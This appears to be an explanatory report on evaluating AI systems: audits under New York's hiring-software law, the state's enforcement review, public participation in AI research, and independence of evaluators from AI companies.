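By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Many reassuring ratios therefore depend on what happened to people the auditors didn't count, though neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate.

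Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which most often affects Native American, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander applicants. The exemption is statistically sound, because ratios for very small groups are unstable. The published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio, but with so few people it would be weak evidence of how the software treats them.

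Other problems were less excusable. Auditors may use invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16 percent of the audit reports were based on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would tend to make any tool look fair because the scores have nothing to do with the applicants. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

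### What the state found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote the article for DCI Consulting Group, which has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement because it sells audits under this law. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

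Using lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. It found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

This is a practical success for public research, because outsiders' lists gave both the city and the state a starting point. But all 32 companies had published something, so the 17 potential violations show that visible compliance was often doubtful. They don't help explain why other companies published nothing.

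The Comptroller also tested the complaints system. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

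The city is right that nobody has shown widespread non-compliance, but in its reply it treats the missing evidence as reassuring. Applicants can't see most violations, and the helpline lost most of the test complaints. To find out how many employers are breaking the law, an agency would have to check for violations itself instead of relying on complaints.

### Whether the city can investigate without a complaint

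Wright and colleagues say that enforcement relies on complaints and that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed. The legal texts largely reconcile these positions.

Wright and colleagues are right that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no investigative powers, but the law also doesn't require a complaint before the city can act. The powers come from the City Charter. The New York City Council's *Local Law 80 of 2020* amended section 2203(f) of the Charter so that the department's commissioner may serve subpoenas and conduct investigations "in response to complaints or upon his or her own initiative". DCWP cited the same section as part of its authority when it adopted the hiring rule. The Comptroller is therefore right about what the city can do.

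Null compliance therefore describes a limit on what outsiders can learn. Students and job seekers can't find out how much weight an employer gives to a score, but DCWP can demand the records. It could, for example, choose 50 large employers at random and ask each what software it uses and why it believes the law does or doesn't apply. That would give the public its first real estimate of the compliance rate.

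### Changing the law

Wright and colleagues propose taking most of the discretion away from employers. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The same rule would then apply to both of the imaginary employers described earlier. Outsiders would still need a way to learn which employers use such systems.

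The researchers also propose a central repository of audits in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues independently recommend one, partly because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick's team had saved a proper copy. A repository would make audits easier to find and compare, but a missing entry would still be ambiguous unless employers that don't use such software also had to file a statement.

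Wright and colleagues' third proposal, a minimum impact ratio, is harder to defend. It would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.33 and carrying on as before. But they accept that any minimum would be arbitrary, and having one would give employers a stronger reason to hide bad results or choose convenient data. Campbell's nail factories had much the same problem. A minimum would probably work only if the city first took away employers' power to exempt themselves and checked the audits properly.

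Even a perfect audit wouldn't show applicants whether they would do better with a human recruiter, who may be more biased than the software. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers also publish results for their alternative to the software. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. That reduces bias from algorithms by definition, but nobody knows whether it made the company's hiring fairer.

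In July 2026 the city's page for the hiring rule still showed the version that took effect in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and public report on how these tools affect employees. In November, WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP, with more money and staff, under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That warning concerns the department's work in general, of which hiring software is only a small part.

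### Political advertising and copyright notices

Auditors can avoid the problem of missing disclosures by supplying the test cases themselves. Matias, Austin Hounsel and Nick Feamster did this in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2022), which examined how Facebook and Google enforced their political advertising policies during the 2018 US election. Their software generated advertisements and coordinated volunteers, who posted 477 of them and recorded what the companies did. The researchers found systematic errors in enforcement.

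The auditors knew how many ads they had posted and what each one contained, so they could recognise a wrong decision without inside access to either company. They generated the ads with software, which also let them vary the content systematically to help show what kind of ad triggers a mistake. But the error rate for invented ads can't be taken as the rate for real ones, because real advertisers submit a different mix. The audit also couldn't establish whether a person or a program had made a particular mistake.

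Sometimes outsiders can't create their own test cases. Rights holders use software to send large numbers of copyright notices demanding that platforms remove material, and it would be unethical to send people false legal threats to see how they react. Matias, with Merry Mou and the legal scholar Jon Penney, instead studied Twitter accounts that had received real notices, comparing how much they posted before and after. The preliminary results, released in 2020 as *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, suggested that people posted less after a notice.

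If so, automated enforcement may discourage lawful speech as well as copying. This is hard to establish because notices weren't sent at random. People are more likely to receive one when they are posting a lot, and an unusually busy period tends to be followed by a quieter one anyway. Comparing recipients with similar, equally busy users who received no notice would help separate the effect of the legal threat from an ordinary lull.

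## Who should evaluate AI: public involvement and independence from companies

The search for New York's hiring audits relied on students instead of specialists, and employers gave it little help. AI evaluators disagree about whether either is a strength. Some scientists think public involvement makes a study fairer but less rigorous, and some evaluators think nobody can judge an AI system properly from outside the company that built it.

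Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, she recalls meeting Matias in 2023 and finding that both had encountered scientists who thought public involvement was probably right ethically but would make the research worse. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argued that public involvement can make evaluations more reliable. They recommend working with "lived-experience experts", people who know a system's effects because they have been subject to it.

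### Five places where the public could help

Matias and Price name five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

In medical trials, equipoise means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. According to HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, Matias and Price use the term for situations where people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept the outcome. The algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney in the United States poses this kind of problem. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) says public input and transparency played a key part in its overhaul. Equipoise makes people more likely to act on a result, but it doesn't make the result more accurate.

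The argument about measurement is stronger. A hospital might judge an AI system by whether patients' costs fall, but costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. Patients and nurses are well placed to notice if that is happening.

Price's best example comes from Chicago, where the police department used to publish its own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to release the full text of the complaints, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism non-profit. Hundreds of volunteers read complaints and sorted them into categories. Data scientists then trained a model on the volunteers' labels to categorise the rest.

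The police had often played down what people reported. Volunteers found allegations of rape and sexual assault that the department had labelled as more routine matters, such as an improper search. A model trained on the department's labels could have matched them perfectly and still missed those cases, because it would have been graded against the same mistaken labels. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police hadn't responded to missing-person reports, which led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

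The example for inference is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen calls about alleged child neglect. The ACLU requested the county's data and audited the tool with HRDAG. Some of the tool's predictors could never change, which HRDAG (2023) describes as "casting permanent suspicion" on families. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, a set of notes on the paper, Giglietto adds that the audit found a bias against Black families that the original evaluation had missed. That evaluation used AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one.

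An example with 100 pairs of families shows how AUC can hide a bias. In each pair, the county later took one family's child into care and left the other's at home. If the tool gives the family whose child was taken the higher score in 76 pairs, its AUC is 0.76. The AUC is the same whether the 24 mistakes are spread evenly across races or nearly all of them rank a Black family that kept its child above a white family that didn't.

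HRDAG presents this audit as a lesson in involving the public. But the audit also needed the county's records and professional statisticians, so it's better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than of lived experience.

Matias and Price's example of explanation is the r/worldnews experiment, in which moderators helped work out how fact-checking might influence a ranking algorithm. Interpretation comes after the results are in, and Giglietto notes that discussing a study with the community can reveal that the platform changed halfway through. Researchers might otherwise mistake that change for an effect of their experiment.

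### Objections to involving the public

Scientists want findings that hold elsewhere, but local knowledge, such as what Chicago's volunteers learned about their city, may not. Matias and Price point out that AI systems often adapt to their social setting, so a laboratory test that ignores the setting may not generalise either. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to repeat the study in a second city before anyone can claim a general result.

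People with a stake in the answer may also find what they expect. The Invisible Institute had sued the police before it recruited the volunteers, some of whom probably expected to find abuse. But the police had a stake too, and until 2020 they alone chose the labels. Releasing the text lets a sceptic read the same complaints and disagree, which is a better safeguard than looking for readers with no opinion about the police.

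Untrained people also make mistakes, and the percentage of labels they agree on can make their work look more reliable than it is. Suppose two volunteers each put 10 percent of complaints in a "sexual misconduct" category. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of complaints, mostly ones that neither put in the category. If they agree on 90 percent, they have covered only 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. That gives a score of 0.44 on kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Any project that relies on volunteers' labels should publish kappa or a similar measure.

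The technical difficulty of AI is a weaker objection. Making Science Public (2025) describes projects that use visualisations to explain parts of the mathematics, or that take patients through the building of a model. These explanations are useful, but a volunteer can recognise a sexual assault that police have filed as an improper search without understanding how a model is trained.

Delay is a harder objection to answer. Organising hundreds of readers takes time, and a company about to release a model won't want to wait. People may give their time more readily when the data helps them directly. Turkopticon, which partly inspired CAT Lab, began as a browser plug-in that let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate the people offering them jobs. As Matias explains in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), workers used the ratings to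 choose jobs, and the data later helped people understand Amazon's platform. This approach works much better for a system people use for years than for a model that needs testing before anyone outside the company has used it.

Involvement can also end before it changes anything. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites evidence that frontline users spot risks developers miss, but finds most participation limited in scope. In a London health project described in *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, people with several long-term illnesses were more interested in predicting periods of wellness than future disease. This would change what a model should measure, but the researchers were still working out how to build such experience into their algorithms.

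Price's conclusion that "the data are clear: public participation improves the science of AI" is too strong. She and Matias show that participation can improve the science, using a literature review and cases that come largely from their own work. Cases chosen this way can't show how often participation helps or how often it wastes time.

Public involvement also has a democratic justification, which doesn't depend on whether it improves the science. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* discusses "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI system, and notes a growing recognition that company employees shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is acceptable. Technical skill doesn't determine who should make that judgement.

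### What a leader should do with an audit

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, April 2026) is for people who may never run an evaluation but have to decide how to respond to one. Matias and his ten co-authors cover what an audit is, what work it involves, how leaders can interpret the results, and what actions the results make possible. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the open-access book describes audits as a basis for changing products and policies.

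A manager reading one of New York's hiring audits would need to ask which applicants it left out. The manager would then need to decide whether to act on a bad result, because the law doesn't require doing so.

Matias compares AI with the food industry of the 19th century, when groceries could poison shoppers. Rebuilding trust in food took decades of popular campaigning, business innovation, regulation and science. By that comparison, audits are only part of what AI needs.

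### The case for keeping a distance

Matias's argument for independence starts with trust. Matias (2020) opens *Why We Need Industry-Independent Research on Tech & Society* with a study whose advice was that people could go on eating as much red meat as they liked. Its lead author had not mentioned funding from the beef industry. Matias writes that even if the science was good, the claims had become much harder to believe.

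Disclosure would have fixed the concealment in that case, but it may not be enough. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) report finding in their own research that grieving families who blame technology companies for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. Even an honest researcher with such funding would therefore miss some of the people who know most about the harm.

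Matias and Epps criticise OpenAI's offer of up to $2 million for research on AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, so OpenAI's programme would pay for about three grants of that size. Matias and Epps expect studies as small as those OpenAI is funding to be inconclusive, and they object even more to OpenAI withholding records of how people use its products.

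They would like AI companies to give 3 to 5 percent of their research budgets to independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did for research on ethics and law. The money would still come from the industry, so the proposal only loosely fits Matias's standard of independence. It could work if a separate body chose the projects and the companies had no say. In September, Matias (2026) recommended an essay in which the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two co-authors warned that public debate would be skewed if AI companies paid for social science and the US government didn't.

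Independent research also has to be fast enough to be useful. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether digital technology harms people. In ScienceBlog's *Science Lags Behind Breakneck Tech Development*, the two researchers say that products change daily or weekly and that a study can be out of date before it is finished.

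Orben and Matias have developed a framework of "minimum viable evidence." Requiring less evidence before acting would protect people sooner, but it would also restrict more things that turn out to be harmless. Public reports could help decide where to look first. But Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* notes that someone charged more than other customers may never know it, because customers don't see what others pay.

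### Research that nobody can repeat

A scientist who depends on a company may also produce work that others can't check. In *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, Matias, Waldrip and Lazer (2026) examined studies of technology platforms in three general scientific journals. They found that other researchers could repeat only 26 percent of them today, and that another 34 percent relied on special arrangements with companies. Studies that used APIs, collected data from public pages or examined non-profit platforms were much easier to repeat.

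A study that nobody can repeat may still be correct, but readers have to take more of it on trust. AI models bring this problem into psychology, where researchers increasingly use them as tools. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment Matias co-wrote, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) recommend open models and standard reporting. The European Open Source AI Index points out that studies using a closed model become vulnerable when the company withdraws it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model, though results from it may not apply to the closed products most people use.

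### The Upworthy archive

Companies could also open their own experiments to everyone. Upworthy, a US media site, tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions and counting the clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues published 32,487 of these experiments, run from 2013 to 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021). The experiments assigned visitors to versions about 538 million times. The archive holds totals for each version and nothing about individuals. Its creators checked it by interviewing seven current and former employees, reading the code and running simulations.

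They still missed a serious fault. In 2023 an outside scholar noticed that some experiments had shown one version far more often than another. If a site splits 10,000 visitors at random between two headlines, each should get about 5,000, and chance would rarely move that by more than 100. A split of 5,300 to 4,700 almost certainly means something has gone wrong.

Matias (2024) thinks the likely cause was a cache, a system that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired, then moved on to the next. Visitors at different times of day would then have seen different headlines, so a headline could do well because of who was online. In a correction to the original paper, Matias, Munger and colleagues report that 7,004 experiments, or 22 percent, may have been affected. Seven research teams that had published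 causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments, and none of the findings changed materially.

Outsiders found the fault about ten years after Upworthy's engineers missed it, and only because the data was public. But the archive's creators also needed former employees to help explain the fault, and they still can't prove what caused it. Upworthy's data was old and unlikely to embarrass anyone when the archive appeared, so a large AI company might be much less willing to share its data. Matias expected a Minnesota law taking effect in 2025 to require technology companies to release similar archives, and he warned that the next one could easily mislead scientists unless someone paid to check it.

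### The case for evaluators inside companies

Some questions are almost impossible to answer from outside an AI company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk from models that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence for this review included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Volunteers could not have tested those models, because the public couldn't use them.

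Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

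Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or end the arrangement. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even with a contractual right to publish. Redactions are less worrying if evaluators say whether the redacted material affected their conclusions, as METR did in its report on the four companies.

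Delays can matter as much as redactions. Meta spent $20 million on studies of its role in the 2020 US election, but did not pay the researchers directly. The journalist Mathew Ingram reports that the results were due in summer 2021 but were postponed several times. The lead researchers attributed the delays to the work of sorting and analysing the data.

Matias doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either company's scheme. The show notes for his interview on Human Centered, a Stanford podcast, describe gaps in knowledge among both technology companies and the public. An evaluator inside OpenAI can examine an unreleased model, but would learn little there about how a year of using it affects a family. Company access is therefore most useful for judging a model's capabilities, while independent research with the public is most useful for learning how it affects people.

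Matias has said very little about catastrophic risk from AI. His closest statements are in an essay with Epps, where they write that companies are releasing AI products to hundreds of millions of people faster than safety science can keep up. In the essay, they call for better and faster research but don't propose a pause in development.

### The Coalition and its lawsuit

Matias co-founded the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in October 2022, when the main worry was that companies would obstruct outside research. In its founding document, the Coalition (2022) promised to support researchers who collect data "with and without permission of tech companies", to develop shared standards for privacy and ethics, and to seek independent funding. Its director told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that it has more than 500 members.

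Collecting data without permission can put people's privacy at risk, and companies have cited that risk to restrict research. CAT Lab's *Sustainably Managing Risks and Threats to Independent Research on Technology and Society* (2024) accepts that some of these concerns are more credible than others. The Coalition's approach makes sense if it holds its own members to its standards as firmly as it wants companies held to access rules.

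Since then the US government has become a threat as well. In May 2025 it announced a policy of denying or revoking visas for foreigners it considers complicit in censoring Americans online. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) says the government barred several Coalition members from the country in late 2025 because of their research on subjects such as online hate speech. The Coalition sued on 9 March 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the Coalition, says in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* that the suit argues the policy violates free speech, is too vague and breaks the law on how agencies make rules.

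The government says the policy protects free speech. It told the court that the policy targets foreigners who help other governments censor American citizens and companies, and that the Coalition had no case because it hadn't been injured, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). US courts also usually give the government wide freedom to decide who may enter the country.

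Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July while the case continues. He found that it treated "a substantial measure of the research, reporting, advocacy, and association" by groups like the Coalition as foreign censorship because of their viewpoint, in a passage quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about whether the suspension covered one paragraph of the policy. On 4 November the court sided with the Coalition and confirmed that it did.
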